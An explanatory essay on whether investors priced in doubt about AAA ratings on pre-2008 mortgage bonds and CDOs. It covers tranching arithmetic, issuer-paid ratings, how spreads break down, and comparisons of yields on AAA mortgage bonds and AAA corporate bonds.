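# Whether bond investors discounted structured-finance credit ratings before 2008

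## How mortgage bonds were rated, sold and priced before 2008

Structured finance means pooling loans or bonds and selling claims on the pool that are paid in a fixed order of priority. Firms in the United States used it to turn home loans into bonds on an enormous scale in the years before the financial crisis of 2007–2009. Three credit rating agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, gave most of this debt their highest grade, AAA, and the firms selling the bonds paid for the grades. In 2007 and 2008 the agencies cut thousands of those grades, often drastically. Economists have since argued about whether buyers took the grades at face value or discounted them, meaning that they doubted the grades and demanded extra yield as a result.

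The dispute concerns mortgage bonds without a government-linked guarantee, and "mortgage bond" here means only these. Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and Ginnie Mae, the US mortgage agencies, bought or guaranteed ordinary home loans that met their standards. Private firms pooled the rest: "jumbo" loans above the agencies' size limit, "Alt-A" loans to people with good credit but limited paperwork or high debts, and "subprime" loans to people with poor credit histories. In *Understanding the Securitization of Subprime Mortgage Credit*, Ashcraft and Schuermann (2008) put private issuance at about $240 billion in 2001 and $1.033 trillion in 2006, when it had overtaken the agencies' $905 billion.

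### Pooling and tranching

The arranger of a deal puts the loans into a separate legal entity, which issues the bonds. The arranger divides the claims on this pool of loans into ranked slices, or tranches, that carry different levels of risk. The lowest-ranked tranche absorbs losses until nothing is left of it, then the next one up does, and so on. Without tranches, every investor would get the same proportional share of the pool, and each share would be as risky as the average loan in it.

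Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, explain the effect with two bonds. Each pays $1, or nothing if it defaults, and has a 10% chance of default. An arranger pools them and sells two $1 claims. The junior claim takes the first dollar of loss, so it fails if either bond fails. The senior claim fails only if both do. If the defaults are independent, the chance of that is 10% of 10%, or 1%, so the arranger has made a fairly safe claim out of two risky bonds. If the defaults are perfectly correlated, the bonds survive or fail together, and the senior claim has the same 10% chance of default as each bond.

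Everything between those two figures depends on the correlation. Write *p* for each bond's chance of default and ρ for the correlation between the defaults. The chance that both bonds fail is then

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*),

which for *p* = 10% comes to 1% plus 9% times ρ. A correlation of 0.2 already makes the senior claim nearly three times as risky as independence would, at 2.8%. The junior claim moves the other way, from 19% under independence down to 10%, and the two chances always add up to 20%. Tranching doesn't remove any risk from the pool. It decides who holds it, and the arranger has to guess the correlation to know how much the senior holder has got.

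A bigger pool produces a larger share of safe claims. With three such bonds and independent defaults, the top claim fails 0.1% of the time, the middle one 2.8% and the bottom one 27.1%, so two-thirds of the money is in claims safer than any of the original bonds. Arrangers could also pool the junior claims and tranche them again. If they combined two junior claims, each with a 19% chance of failure, from separate two-bond pools, the new senior claim would fail only 3.6% of the time, provided defaults were still independent. A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) is a pool of bonds or tranches divided in this way, and many CDOs before the crisis held the lower tranches of mortgage bonds.

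Each round of pooling and tranching magnifies mistakes. Coval and colleagues simulated pools of 100 bonds, each with a 5% chance of default over five years, and then built a CDO from the middle tranches of 40 such pools. Even the CDO's own middle tranche earned a AAA rating. When they raised the bonds' chance of default to 7.5%, that tranche's rating fell to the BBB range, and at 10% the tranche lost half its expected payoff. The senior tranches of the original pools lost only about 0.01% of their expected payoff at 10%. AAA structured bonds therefore varied widely in risk, and one backed directly by mortgages was generally much safer than one from a CDO built out of junior mortgage-bond tranches.

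Ashcraft and Schuermann analyze GSAMP Trust 2006-NC2, a deal that held about $881 million of subprime loans made by New Century. In the summary below, subordination is the share of the pool that must be lost before a tranche loses anything. The last column gives the interest each tranche paid above LIBOR, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). LIBOR was the rate at which large banks lent to one another.

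| Tranches, by S&P rating | Share of pool | Subordination | Margin over LIBOR (bp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA (five tranches) | 79.35% | 20.65% or more | 7–24 |
| AA+ to AA− | 9.20% | 11.45–16.60% | 30–32 |
| A+ to A− | 4.90% | 6.55–9.75% | 35–46 |
| BBB+ to BBB− | 3.45% | 3.10–5.15% | 90–205 |
| BB+ and BB | 1.70% | 1.40–2.40% | 250 |
| Unrated | 1.40% | none | leftover interest |

Nearly four-fifths of a pool of subprime loans thus became AAA debt. Besides subordination, surplus interest from the loans protected holders. The borrowers paid 8.30% on average, while the bonds, fees and hedging cost about 6.19%, and the difference of 2.11% a year was available to cover losses before any tranche bore them.

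### What a rating expressed, and who paid for it

A credit rating is an agency's opinion on whether a borrower or a bond will pay what it owes. From highest to lowest, S&P's "investment grade" ratings are AAA, AA, A and BBB (Moody's writes Aaa, Aa, A and Baa). Ratings of BB and below fall outside investment grade. Plus and minus signs mark finer steps, called notches. S&P rated the probability of default, while Moody's rated something closer to expected loss, which is the probability of default multiplied by the share of the money lost in a default. In Fitch's historical figures for corporate bonds, which Coval and colleagues reproduce, a AAA bond had a 0.19% chance of defaulting within ten years and a BBB bond had a 3.74% chance.

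To rate a mortgage bond, an agency estimated how likely each level of loss on the pool was, using the borrowers' credit scores, the size of the loans relative to the houses and a forecast of economic conditions. It then looked for the cushion *c* at which the chance of losses *L* overrunning it matched the default rate that went with the grade:

Pr(*L* > *c*) = default probability for that grade.

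A AAA rating implies a tiny probability of default, so a AAA tranche needs a thick cushion against losses. The method for calculating that cushion is sound enough, but the result is only as good as the loss estimates used. Coval and colleagues quote an investor's account of a March 2007 call with Fitch, whose staff said their model assumed house prices would keep rising by a low to mid single-digit percentage a year. They said the model would break down completely if prices fell by 1% to 2% for an extended period, and that with a 2% fall the damage might reach the AA or AAA tranches.

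The agencies rated corporate and securitized bonds on the same scale. S&P wrote in 2007 that a AAA corporate bond and a AAA securitized one should have the same credit quality, and Moody's had made a similar claim in 2004 for every country, industry and type of debt. Issuers liked the shared scale because many investors worked under rules written in terms of ratings, and a familiar grade let them buy an unfamiliar product. Coval and colleagues call the result an "illusion of comparability". A company in trouble can change its plans or raise new capital, but a pool of mortgages cannot, as Ashcraft and Schuermann point out. Corporate ratings also relied more on an analyst's judgement of one firm, and mortgage ratings more on a model. Finally, a senior tranche tends to fail only when the whole economy is doing badly, and ratings don't account for that timing, though it matters to investors.

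Since the early 1970s, rating agencies have charged bond issuers rather than investors. Ashcraft and Schuermann report that S&P charged up to 12 basis points of the amount issued for structured deals, compared with a maximum of 4.25 for corporate bonds. At those rates, the fee on a $1 billion issue would be $1.2 million for a structured deal and $425,000 for a corporate bond. Moody's earned 44% of its 2006 revenue from structured finance and 32% from corporate bonds. Issuers paid close to $5 billion for ratings of all kinds that year, according to Brookings' *Credit Rating Agencies in the Crosshairs*.

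An agency paid by the issuer may give a favorable rating to keep its business. He, Qian and Strahan (2011) argue in *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* that this risk was greater for mortgage bonds than for corporate bonds, because a small number of large issuers brought many deals and could take them to another agency. But in 2005 a committee of central bankers at the Bank for International Settlements concluded that the conflict of interest was unlikely to be materially worse than in ordinary bond ratings, since agencies had reputations to protect. The payment arrangement was not hidden, so professional buyers could know who had paid for a rating.

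About 60% of structured products worldwide carried a AAA rating, compared with under 1% of corporate issues, according to Fitch figures cited by Coval and colleagues. Among private mortgage bonds, He and colleagues also count roughly 60% of tranches as AAA, but these tranches were larger and accounted for about 90% of the total value. Benmelech and Dlugosz report in *The Credit Rating Crisis* (2010) that structured finance as a whole totaled more than $11 trillion by December 2008, or 35% of outstanding US bond debt.

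### How a new tranche was priced

Buyers' opinions of a new mortgage bond affected its interest rate but hardly changed its price, whereas buyers' opinions of a company affect the price of the shares it sells.

Adelino (2010), in *Essays on Securitization and the Resolution of Financial Distress*, describes how the bonds were sold, based on what people in the industry told him. The arranging bank set the yield spread, meaning the yield above a reference rate, as close as it could to what similar bonds were earning in the secondary market. It then collected orders from investors and allocated the bonds in proportion to them, without an auction. The bank had good reason to set the spread accurately, because too low a spread attracted too few orders and forced the issuer to sell below face value at a loss. When the spread was too high, investors ordered more bonds than were available and received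 less than they wanted. New tranches therefore sold at or near par, about $100 for each $100 of principal.

When a bond sells at par, its yield equals its coupon, the interest it promises to pay. An investor who wanted a better return for a doubtful tranche got it through a higher coupon. Researchers can use coupons to test what investors believed because they are on record for tens of thousands of tranches and date from the day of sale, before anybody knew how the loans would turn out.

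Adelino had no issue prices for his 67,412 tranches, so he assumed, reasonably, that they were sold at par. He relied on industry sources and on market reports from July 2008, in which the overwhelming majority of mortgage bonds had been issued within 1% of par. Where the assumption fails, he argues, the measured spreads are noisier, which makes it harder to find a link between spreads and later trouble.

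The reference rate for a tranche's spread depends on whether the tranche pays a floating or a fixed rate. About half of the tranches Adelino studied paid a floating rate, which was reset as market rates moved, and 97% of these followed one-month LIBOR. Their spread is the margin stated in the contract. LIBOR was 5.32% when the New Century deal came out, so its AAA tranche with a margin of 24 basis points initially paid 5.56%. Other tranches paid a fixed rate, and their spread is usually measured as the coupon minus the yield on a US Treasury bond of similar maturity. Researchers match the Treasury bond to the tranche's weighted-average life, the average time until its principal is repaid, rather than to its stated maturity. Homeowners move or refinance and pay off their loans early, so investors in a tranche with a nominal life of 30 years might expect their principal back within one.

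Spreads over LIBOR and spreads over Treasuries measure different things, because banks normally pay more to borrow than the US government does. Suppose a tranche with a three-year life pays LIBOR plus 50 basis points. Adelino would add the 50 to the three-year swap rate (the fixed rate that the market will exchange for floating LIBOR payments) and subtract the three-year Treasury yield. If the swap rate were 5.3% and the Treasury yield 4.8%, the spread would be 100 basis points. In their paper, He and colleagues leave floating-rate spreads unconverted and would record 50 for the same bond. Their average of 147 basis points across all ratings mixes the two measures, so it can't be compared with Adelino's figures without adjustment.

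The spread also reflects more than credit risk. In the New Century deal, the five AAA tranches paid between 7 and 24 basis points over LIBOR, although they had the same rating and the same loan originator. Adelino notes that AAA tranches within one deal typically differed in seniority and in their exposure to early repayment and to interest rates. Investors charged for these differences too.

### The collapse of the ratings

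The mass downgrades began on July 10, 2007. That day Moody's cut its ratings on $5.2 billion of mortgage bonds and S&P put another $7.35 billion under review, according to the Center for Public Integrity. In the two weeks around that date, the agencies were still giving new deals investment-grade ratings.

Benmelech and Dlugosz counted Moody's downgrades across all of structured finance and found 986 in 2006, 8,109 in 2007 and 36,880 in 2008 up to late September. Moody's downgraded some tranches more than once, so the 2007 and 2008 downgrades affected 36,346 tranches, nearly a third of which had been rated AAA. The average downgrade grew from 2.5 notches in 2006 to 4.7 in 2007 and 5.6 in 2008; five notches is the distance from AAA to plain A. About 64% of the downgrades in 2007 and 2008 hit securities backed by home equity loans or first mortgages.

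Corporate bonds had fared better even in 2002, their worst year in the same records, when Moody's downgraded 30% of them at least once, but by only 1.8 notches on average. Benmelech and Dlugosz conclude that structured ratings had been inflated from the start. The comparison is imperfect, because falling house prices hurt mortgage pools directly but most companies only indirectly. Still, bad luck alone seems unlikely to explain why 86% of the tranches that eventually fell eight notches or more dated from 2006 to 2008.

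AAA tranches of CDOs were downgraded earlier than those of mortgage bonds. During 2007, Moody's downgraded 14% of its AAA tranches in CDOs of asset-backed securities, according to Coval and colleagues. In Adelino's data on mortgage bonds, almost every AAA tranche still had its rating at the end of that year, but 16% had lost it nine months later. A downgrade is a change of opinion, not a missed payment, so these figures do not show how much money AAA holders lost. Lower down the ratings scale, an index of subprime bonds that had started out at BBB in early 2007 was trading at about 5 cents on the dollar by August 2008.

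Official inquiries mainly blamed the rating agencies, but also the investors who relied on them. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, set up by Congress, reported in January 2011 that mortgage securities could not have sold without the agencies' seal of approval. "Investors relied on them, often blindly," it wrote (quoted in Calculated Risk, 2011). Four members dissented from the majority's report, as Rusch noted in *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report*. A Senate subcommittee that same year called inaccurate AAA ratings "a key cause of the financial crisis", according to HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a 'key cause' of the financial crisis*. Economists had made similar criticisms earlier. Alan Blinder of Princeton wrote in September 2007 that investors had placed too much faith in the agencies, and Coval and colleagues describe investors who left their research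 to the agencies.

It is hard to dispute that the ratings failed, but heavy losses can't establish that buyers relied on them blindly, because people also lose money on risks they knew about and charged for. Ashcraft and Schuermann noted in March 2008 that investors had been demanding a higher yield on structured bonds than on corporate bonds with the same rating, and they thought this should have been a clue that the risk was higher. If every buyer had believed that AAA meant the same thing on both, it is not obvious why structured bonds should have paid more, though distrust of the rating is only one possible reason.

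## What counts as discounting a rating

The extra yield on structured bonds counts as discounting only if buyers demanded it because they doubted the ratings. To detect that doubt in yields, a researcher has to know what other reasons buyers had for demanding extra yield, and roughly how much yield a given amount of doubt should add.

### What a yield spread pays for

Elton, Gruber and colleagues (1999), in *Explaining the Rate Spread on Corporate Bonds*, give four reasons why companies pay more than the US government to borrow. Some companies default. States tax the interest on corporate bonds but not on Treasuries. Corporate bonds are harder to trade. And their returns are riskier, partly because they tend to fall when the stock market does. Mortgage bonds add early repayment, which tends to come when interest rates have dropped and the money will earn less elsewhere. For a study of ratings,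 these reasons reduce to three terms:

spread = expected annual loss + risk premium + pay for illiquidity, early repayment and other features.

The risk premium is the extra return investors want on top of the expected loss because the losses would come in bad economic times. The last term includes tax.

Doubt about a rating can enter the first two terms. A buyer who suspects that a AAA bond is really weaker expects larger losses, and if those losses seem likely to arrive in a recession, the buyer will want a larger risk premium too. But the premium can also be high when nobody doubts the rating. Coval and colleagues give the example of a catastrophe bond, which stops paying after, say, a hurricane. A hurricane does little to the world economy, so investors ask for hardly more than the expected loss. A senior tranche with the same chance of default, but which fails only in a slump, has to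 pay more. (Economists have used stock-option prices to estimate how much more.)

On highly rated bonds, expected loss is a small part of the spread. Elton and colleagues studied bonds from 1987 to 1996 and had too few AAA bonds to analyze, but ten-year AA industrial bonds paid about 60 basis points over Treasuries. They estimate that expected default accounts for 5 of these and state tax for 29, and they attribute much of the remaining 27 to risk. The remainder on BBB bonds was about 50 basis points. In *The credit spread puzzle*, Amato and Remolona (2003) report that expected loss was an even smaller share of the spread on AAA corporate bonds with three to five years to maturity. Between 1997 and 2003, the spread on these bonds averaged 64 basis points, 355 times the expected loss of 0.18.

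Amato and Remolona think investors demand such high yields partly because they can't spread default risk widely enough. They imagine $3 million divided equally among 100 bonds, each with a 0.5% chance of default and a 50% recovery. The expected loss is $7,500, but there is more than a 1% chance of losing $45,000 if defaults are independent.

Other economists divide the spread differently. Longstaff, Mithal and Neis used the prices of credit default swaps, contracts that compensate the buyer if a bond defaults, and found that default risk makes up most of the corporate spread. Swap prices include a risk premium as well as the expected loss, so this finding is compatible with tiny expected losses. It is harder to reconcile with *How Much of the Corporate-Treasury Yield Spread Is Due to Credit Risk?* (2012), in which Huang and Huang fitted a range of models to past default losses and to the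 extra return on stocks. Credit risk explained only a small fraction of investment-grade spreads in those models.

Researchers still disagree about how to explain spreads on ordinary corporate bonds, so nobody can calculate to within a few basis points what a AAA mortgage bond should have paid. Researchers therefore have to test for discounting by comparing bonds with one another.

### How small a trace doubt leaves

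Fitch's historical ten-year default rates of 0.19% for AAA bonds and 3.74% for BBB bonds come to about 0.02% and 0.38% a year. If investors recover half of a bond's face value after a default, which is at the top of the usual range of 40% to 50% for senior corporate debt, then an investor who fully trusts the ratings would expect to lose 0.01% a year, or 1 basis point, on a AAA bond and 19 basis points on a BBB bond.

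Now take a buyer who sees a 10% chance that a AAA bond is really a BBB. The buyer's expected loss is

(0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 19) = 2.8 basis points a year.

The doubt has added about 2 basis points, or $180 a year on a $1 million holding. Even a buyer who felt certain that the bond was a BBB would add only 18, because default rates differ so little within investment grade. Fear of something worse has a larger effect, as the same calculation shows for lower grades:

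| What the AAA bond might really be | Ten-year default rate | Expected loss (bp a year) | Extra yield for a 10% chance of this (bp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBB | 3.74% | 19 | 2 |
| BB | 13.53% | 73 | 7 |
| B | 27.67% | 162 | 16 |
| CCC | 48.52% | 332 | 33 |

Coval and colleagues cite a report that 27 of 30 AAA tranches in CDOs that Merrill Lynch underwrote in 2007 ended up below investment grade. A rating error on the senior tranche of an ordinary pool could matter far less. In their simulation, doubling the default rate reduced the senior tranche's expected payoff by only about 0.01% but lowered its rating from AAA to the single-A range. An agency could therefore misrate such a tranche by several notches with almost no loss to the holder, and even a buyer who saw the mistake would have had little reason to ask for more yield.

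These figures leave out the risk premium. A rough way to include it is to use the difference in spreads between the grades. In Amato and Remolona's data, BBB bonds with three to five years to run had a spread of 171 basis points, 107 more than AAA bonds, although their expected loss was only 20 higher. A buyer who saw a 10% chance that a AAA bond deserved a BBB rating would therefore add 11 basis points, rather than the 2 implied by expected loss alone. This may be too much, because part of the gap compensates for illiquidity, or too little, because a flaw in an agency's mortgage model would affect many bonds at once and investors couldn't diversify it away.

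Modest distrust of ratings is hard to distinguish from the other things that move spreads. Spreads on the five AAA tranches in the New Century deal differed by as much as 17 basis points. Amato and Remolona cite an estimate that buying and later selling a corporate bond costs about 27 basis points, or more than 5 a year for an investor who holds it for five years. A sample of tens of thousands of tranches will average out random differences, but not differences that are correlated with doubt about the ratings. If the tranches with the most questionable ratings were also the hardest to sell, their extra yield could have compensated investors for either problem.

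A test that finds no discount doesn't show that buyers fully trusted the ratings. A large yield gap is no easier to interpret. Suppose AAA mortgage bonds paid 30 basis points more than comparable AAA corporate bonds. Expected loss alone could not explain that gap even if buyers were certain the mortgage bonds were really BBBs, though it could if buyers saw a 19% chance that they were really Bs. Otherwise, most of the gap would have to be a risk premium or compensation for some other feature.

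### Three questions about the price

People who argue about whether investors discounted the ratings often mean different things. They may mean that prices reflected information beyond the rating, that investors demanded extra yield because they doubted the agencies, or that this extra yield was large enough. One of these claims can be true while another is false.

Three hypothetical kinds of buyer illustrate the possible answers. Under full reliance, buyers treat the rating as all they need to know about credit risk. Under partial discounting, they demand some extra yield for their doubts, but less than the evidence at the time justified. Under full insight, they use everything anyone could have known on the day of sale and demand enough yield to reflect all of it. Buyers with full insight could still lose money because they couldn't foresee what would happen after the sale. The predictions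 below assume that researchers have adjusted for early repayment, liquidity and other features, and that the ratings were too generous on average.

| Question | Full reliance | Partial discounting | Full insight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among bonds with the same rating, did a higher yield predict worse results? | No | Yes, but facts known at the sale could improve the prediction | Yes, and facts known at the sale add nothing |
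| Did yields rise where there was reason to doubt the agency? | No | Yes, by less than the added risk | Yes, by the full added risk |
| Was the extra yield enough for the risk? | No | No, but the shortfall is smaller | Yes, judged by what was known at the sale |

Investors who used information beyond the rating did not rely fully on the rating, but they did not necessarily distrust it. Each grade covers a range of risks, so investors could think an agency honest and competent and still demand a higher yield on one AAA security than on another because its loans were riskier. To detect doubt about the agency, a researcher needs some sign that the rating itself was suspect and has to check whether yields responded to that sign.

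A single rating can be a sign of rating shopping, in which issuers seek opinions from several agencies and publish only the favorable ones. *Does the Market Understand Rating Shopping?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2016) found that below AAA, tranches with one rating lost more than those with several. Initial yields predicted losses among the single-rated tranches but not among the others. Buyers seem to have done more of their own analysis where the published rating was least informative, which is some evidence that they distrusted ratings selectively. The comparison is less useful for AAA tranches, because 93% of them had two or three ratings, and these agreed 97% of the time.

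Buyers can also doubt a rating and still demand too little yield. Coval and colleagues believe that AAA structured bonds offered attractive yields compared with corporate bonds of the same rating, but that these yields were too low for the true risk. If the evidence warranted another 50 basis points and buyers asked for only 10, they discounted the rating and were still underpaid. Conversely, buyers who never questioned a rating might earn enough to cover a bond's losses, but only because they wanted compensation for illiquidity.

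A fully informed investor would still have used ratings. *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom* (Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery, 2010) found that among subprime and Alt-A deals from 2001 to 2007, riskier pools received a smaller share of high ratings, so the ratings contained useful information. It also found that rating standards slipped between early 2005 and mid-2007. If this was visible at the time, a fully informed investor would have demanded a higher yield on a AAA tranche from 2006 than on one from 2004 with similar loans and the same cushion against losses.

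### Whose doubts a price reflects

All these tests concern what the market charged. They can't show what any particular pension fund or bank believed, because investors with different beliefs buy at the same price.

Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, considers a market with two contracts, one that pays $1 if an event happens and one that pays $1 if it doesn't. Traders have fixed budgets, disagree about the odds and care only about their average winnings, so each spends their whole budget on whichever contract they think is underpriced. The market supplies equal numbers of the two contracts, so if the "yes" contract costs 75 cents, 75% of the money is on "yes". If rich and poor traders also hold similar views, 75% of traders think the event is more than 75% likely.

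Their average belief could still be anywhere from about 56%, if the doubters give the event no chance and the others are barely above 75%, to about 94%, if the doubters are just below 75% and the others are almost certain. For a price *p*, the limits are *p*² and 2*p* − *p*². The range is narrow in absolute terms when *p* is close to zero, but it is still wide relative to the small default probabilities of AAA bonds. A contract on default that cost 0.19% of its payout, in line with Fitch's ten-year rate, would fit an average belief between almost zero and 0.38%.

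Manski warns that even these limits fail if traders' budgets are related to their beliefs. If traders dislike risk, the price also depends on that. Wolfers and Zitzewitz, in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, reply that in a broad class of models the price is usually close to the average belief. Even if that holds for bonds, the average could be the same whether everyone has mild doubts or a few people have severe ones.

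Bond investors can also choose not to buy, an option that Manski's traders don't use. Scheinkman explains in *Speculation, Trading, and Bubbles* that when beliefs differ, the price depends on the least optimistic investor who is still buying. Suppose half of the investors in a new tranche trust its rating and will accept 20 basis points over LIBOR, while the other half distrust it and want 60. If the trusting half has enough money to buy the whole tranche, the bank can sell it at 20, and a researcher will find no discount although half the market distrusted the rating. If the tranche is too large for them, the bank has to offer everybody 60. The trusting buyers then get 40 basis points more than they required, and the researcher will attribute to them a discount they didn't apply.

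Investors differ in tolerance for risk, sophistication and the ability to hedge, as well as in their opinions. Geanakoplos (2010), in slides for the US inquiry into the financial crisis, lists these three among the things that separate an asset's natural buyers from the public. A bank that could insure cheaply against default might have accepted a low yield on a bond even if it thought the rating worthless.

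## Comparing AAA mortgage bonds with AAA corporate bonds

Investors who trusted all AAA ratings equally should have accepted the same yield on AAA mortgage bonds as on otherwise similar AAA corporate bonds. Ashcraft and Schuermann and Coval and colleagues thought that structured bonds paid more. The evidence for this is good for CDOs but mixed for bonds backed directly by home loans, which can appear to have paid either more or less than corporate bonds, depending on the reference rate and the corporate bonds a researcher chooses.

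### The spreads on record

The fullest early figures come from Europe. Firla-Cuchra (2005), in *Explaining Launch Spreads on Structured Bonds*, used JP Morgan's records of 5,161 tranches issued between 1987 and 2003. AAA tranches backed by home loans paid an average of 28 basis points over their reference rate when issued. AAA tranches of CDOs paid 45, and those backed by commercial property loans paid 52. More than 86% of all the tranches had a floating rate, so the reference rate was usually LIBOR or its euro equivalent, Euribor.

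In the United States in 2005, AAA tranches of CDOs made from loans to risky companies had an average spread of 25 basis points over LIBOR, and those of CDOs made from other structured bonds averaged 30, according to Asset Securitization Report's *UBS* (2005). Corporate bond spreads are usually measured against Treasuries instead. In 2006, the yield on Moody's index of Aaa corporate bonds stayed between 71 and 90 basis points above the ten-year Treasury yield, according to Convextrade's *Aaa-10Y Treasury Spread in 2006*. The table below adds Amato and Remolona's corporate average and the New Century subprime deal.

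| AAA bonds | Period | Spread (bp) | Measured over |
|---|---|---|---|
| European, home loans | 1987–2003 | 28 | Mostly LIBOR or Euribor |
| European, commercial property loans | 1987–2003 | 52 | Mostly LIBOR or Euribor |
| European CDOs | 1987–2003 | 45 | Mostly LIBOR or Euribor |
| US corporate, three to five years | 1997–2003 | 64 | Treasuries |
| US CDOs of company loans | 2005 | 25 | LIBOR |
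| US CDOs of structured bonds | 2005 | 30 | LIBOR |
| US subprime loans (New Century deal) | 2006 | 7–24 | LIBOR |
| US corporate, long-dated | 2006 | 71–90 | Ten-year Treasury |

In the third column, AAA corporate bonds paid at least twice as much as AAA bonds backed by home loans, the reverse of the usual claim, but most of that difference comes from the reference rates.

### One pair of bonds, compared five ways

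The highest-paying AAA tranche in the New Century deal paid 24 basis points over LIBOR. Moody's corporate index paid 80 basis points over Treasuries at about the middle of its 2006 range, so the mortgage tranche seems to have paid 56 basis points less.

The mortgage tranche's spread over Treasuries is its LIBOR margin plus the difference between the swap rate and the Treasury yield. If that difference was 50 basis points, as in the earlier example, the tranche paid 74 basis points over Treasuries, only 6 less than the corporate index.

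The maturities still don't match. Moody's index covers bonds with at least 20 years to run, according to Longtermtrends' *bond yield spreads*, while the mortgage tranches that He and colleagues studied had an average life of 5.6 years. Amato and Remolona's corporate bonds are closer in maturity, with three to five years to run. Their average spread was 64 basis points, and the mortgage tranches paid 10 basis points more.

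That average covers 1997 to 2003, however, and corporate spreads had probably narrowed by 2006. The Federal Reserve's *Spreads of Corporate Bond Yields over Comparable Off-the-Run Treasury Yields* shows spreads on AA corporate bonds ranging from 40 to 200 basis points between 1998 and 2008. If a short AAA corporate bond paid a spread of 40 basis points in 2006, the mortgage tranche paid 34 more. That gap would have been half as large if the comparison had used the lowest-paying AAA tranche in the same deal, which had a margin of 7 basis points.

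| Comparison | Mortgage tranche (bp) | Corporate bonds (bp) | Gap (bp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads as quoted | 24 | 80 | −56 |
| Both over Treasuries | 74 | 80 | −6 |
| Shorter corporate bonds, 1997–2003 average | 74 | 64 | +10 |
| Shorter corporate bonds, low estimate for 2006 | 74 | 40 | +34 |
| Lowest-paying AAA tranche, same low estimate | 57 | 40 | +17 |

The last three rows give the fairest comparison because they use the same reference rate and similar maturities. They suggest that these mortgage bonds paid somewhat more than AAA corporate bonds. But this result is fragile, because the 10-basis-point gap disappears if the swap rate was only 40 basis points above the Treasury yield.

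### Which structured bonds paid more

Marques and Pinto (2020), in *A Comparative Analysis of Ex Ante Credit Spreads*, made the same adjustment for 24,525 European bonds issued between 2000 and 2016. They converted each floating-rate bond to a fixed rate, using the swap rate for its maturity on the day of issue, and then measured every bond's spread over government bonds. The spreads would not have been comparable otherwise, because 83% of the corporate bonds paid a fixed rate but only 5% of the mortgage-backed bonds did.

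Bonds issued before Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008 had average spreads of 142 basis points for CDOs, 85 for mortgage-backed bonds and 84 for corporate bonds. These averages cover all ratings, and the mix of ratings differed by bond type. When Marques and Pinto compared bonds with similar ratings, CDO tranches paid more than corporate bonds on average, while investment-grade mortgage-backed bonds paid about the same or less. They found similar results for the pre-crisis years alone and when they compared bonds of similar maturity.

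So the claim that structured bonds paid more is true of European CDOs but not of European mortgage-backed bonds in general. Marques and Pinto's mortgage category includes loans on commercial property as well as homes and contains no American subprime deals, so it doesn't show whether the bonds whose ratings collapsed paid more. *Final Demand for Structured Finance Securities*, a study of American life insurers, reports that highly rated structured securities yielded more than other bonds with similar ratings. This agrees with the better-matched comparisons for the New Century tranche, although the study's finding is for structured securities as a group.

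The gap also changed over time. In *CMBS Subordination, Ratings Inflation, and Regulatory-Capital Arbitrage*, Stanton and Wallace (2012) subtracted corporate yields from the yields on US commercial mortgage bonds with the same rating, from mid-2002 to 2006. In 2002, regulators reduced the capital that banks had to hold against AAA and AA commercial mortgage bonds, and the difference for those ratings then fell substantially. It didn't fall in the same way for BBB bonds, which got no such relief. Because they set the difference to zero at the start, their chart shows that investors came to accept less yield on AAA commercial mortgage bonds relative to corporate bonds, but not which yielded more.

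They took AAA corporate yields from Moody's long-dated index, while the loans behind commercial mortgage bonds typically ran for about ten years. A change in the difference between ten-year and twenty-year interest rates would therefore move the measured gap even if investors' views of credit risk had not changed. They took BBB corporate yields from Bloomberg, so some of the contrast between AAA and BBB could come from differences between the two data providers.

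Spreads late in the boom don't seem to show growing distrust of AAA ratings, which should have widened the gap as rating standards slipped. Besides the narrowing in commercial mortgage bonds, Asset Securitization Report noted in 2005 that spreads on AAA tranches of CDOs made from structured bonds were at a record low, while spreads on BBB tranches were still 65 basis points above theirs. But the spread on Moody's corporate index also fell by more than a quarter in 2005, according to Convextrade, so part of the decline in CDO spreads probably reflected a general decline. Neither the commercial mortgage evidence nor the CDO evidence covers bonds backed directly by home loans.

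### Why equally rated bonds paid different yields

Even a perfect choice of reference rate leaves other differences between the bonds, and several of them are as large as the gap itself.

Differences in expected life can distort a comparison of AAA mortgage bonds with AAA corporate bonds. In Firla-Cuchra's sample, AAA tranches with an expected life of less than five years had an average spread of 29 basis points. The average rose to 41 for a life of five to ten years, 51 for ten to fifteen, and 78 for more than fifteen. These groups contain different kinds of assets, so the extra years don't account for the entire increase. Still, pairing a short mortgage tranche with a long corporate bond could easily hide a gap of 30 basis points or create a false one.

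Early repayment affects fixed-rate tranches most. Suppose an investor pays $100 for a tranche that pays 6% and should last five years. After one year, market interest rates fall to 5%, homeowners refinance, and the investor gets the $100 back. Reinvesting it at 5% brings in $1 less in each of the remaining four years, or $4 in total. If the chance of this is one in four, the expected cost is $1. The investor will hold the tranche for four years on average, so an extra 25 basis points a year would cover this cost, which is unrelated to credit risk.

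Early repayment hurts holders of floating-rate tranches less, because their interest would have fallen with market rates anyway. Firla-Cuchra adds that most European borrowers had variable-rate loans and therefore little reason to refinance when rates fell. Fixed-rate American mortgage bonds had to compensate investors for much more of this risk, so their raw spreads over Treasuries overstate the compensation for credit risk. Analysts can remove the cost of early repayment by calculating an option-adjusted spread, as Marques and Pinto did. For mortgage bonds, this requires a model of when homeowners will repay, and errors in the model distort the spread.

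Bonds that are hard to resell also have to pay more. Among the European AAA tranches, those of up to $25 million paid 49 basis points and those above $500 million paid 27. Small tranches were common in the United States, where the median across all ratings in He and colleagues' data was $14 million. But size may not be a reliable measure of how easily a tranche could be sold. When Firla-Cuchra added deal size to his analysis, tranches in larger deals paid less, but for deals of the same size, larger tranches paid slightly more, if anything. He took this to mean that investors valued the easier trading that came with a big deal, but that each tranche had a limited pool of buyers.

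Two AAA tranches can also differ in how well they are protected from losses. GlobalCapital's *Sub Triple-As Seen On New Deals* describes Longhorn CDO III, a $300 million CDO made from corporate loans. Buyers accepted 55 basis points over LIBOR on its most senior AAA tranche but demanded 111 on the next, also rated AAA, which had to absorb losses first. A study that included only the most senior tranches would find a much smaller difference in spread from corporate bonds than one that included both.

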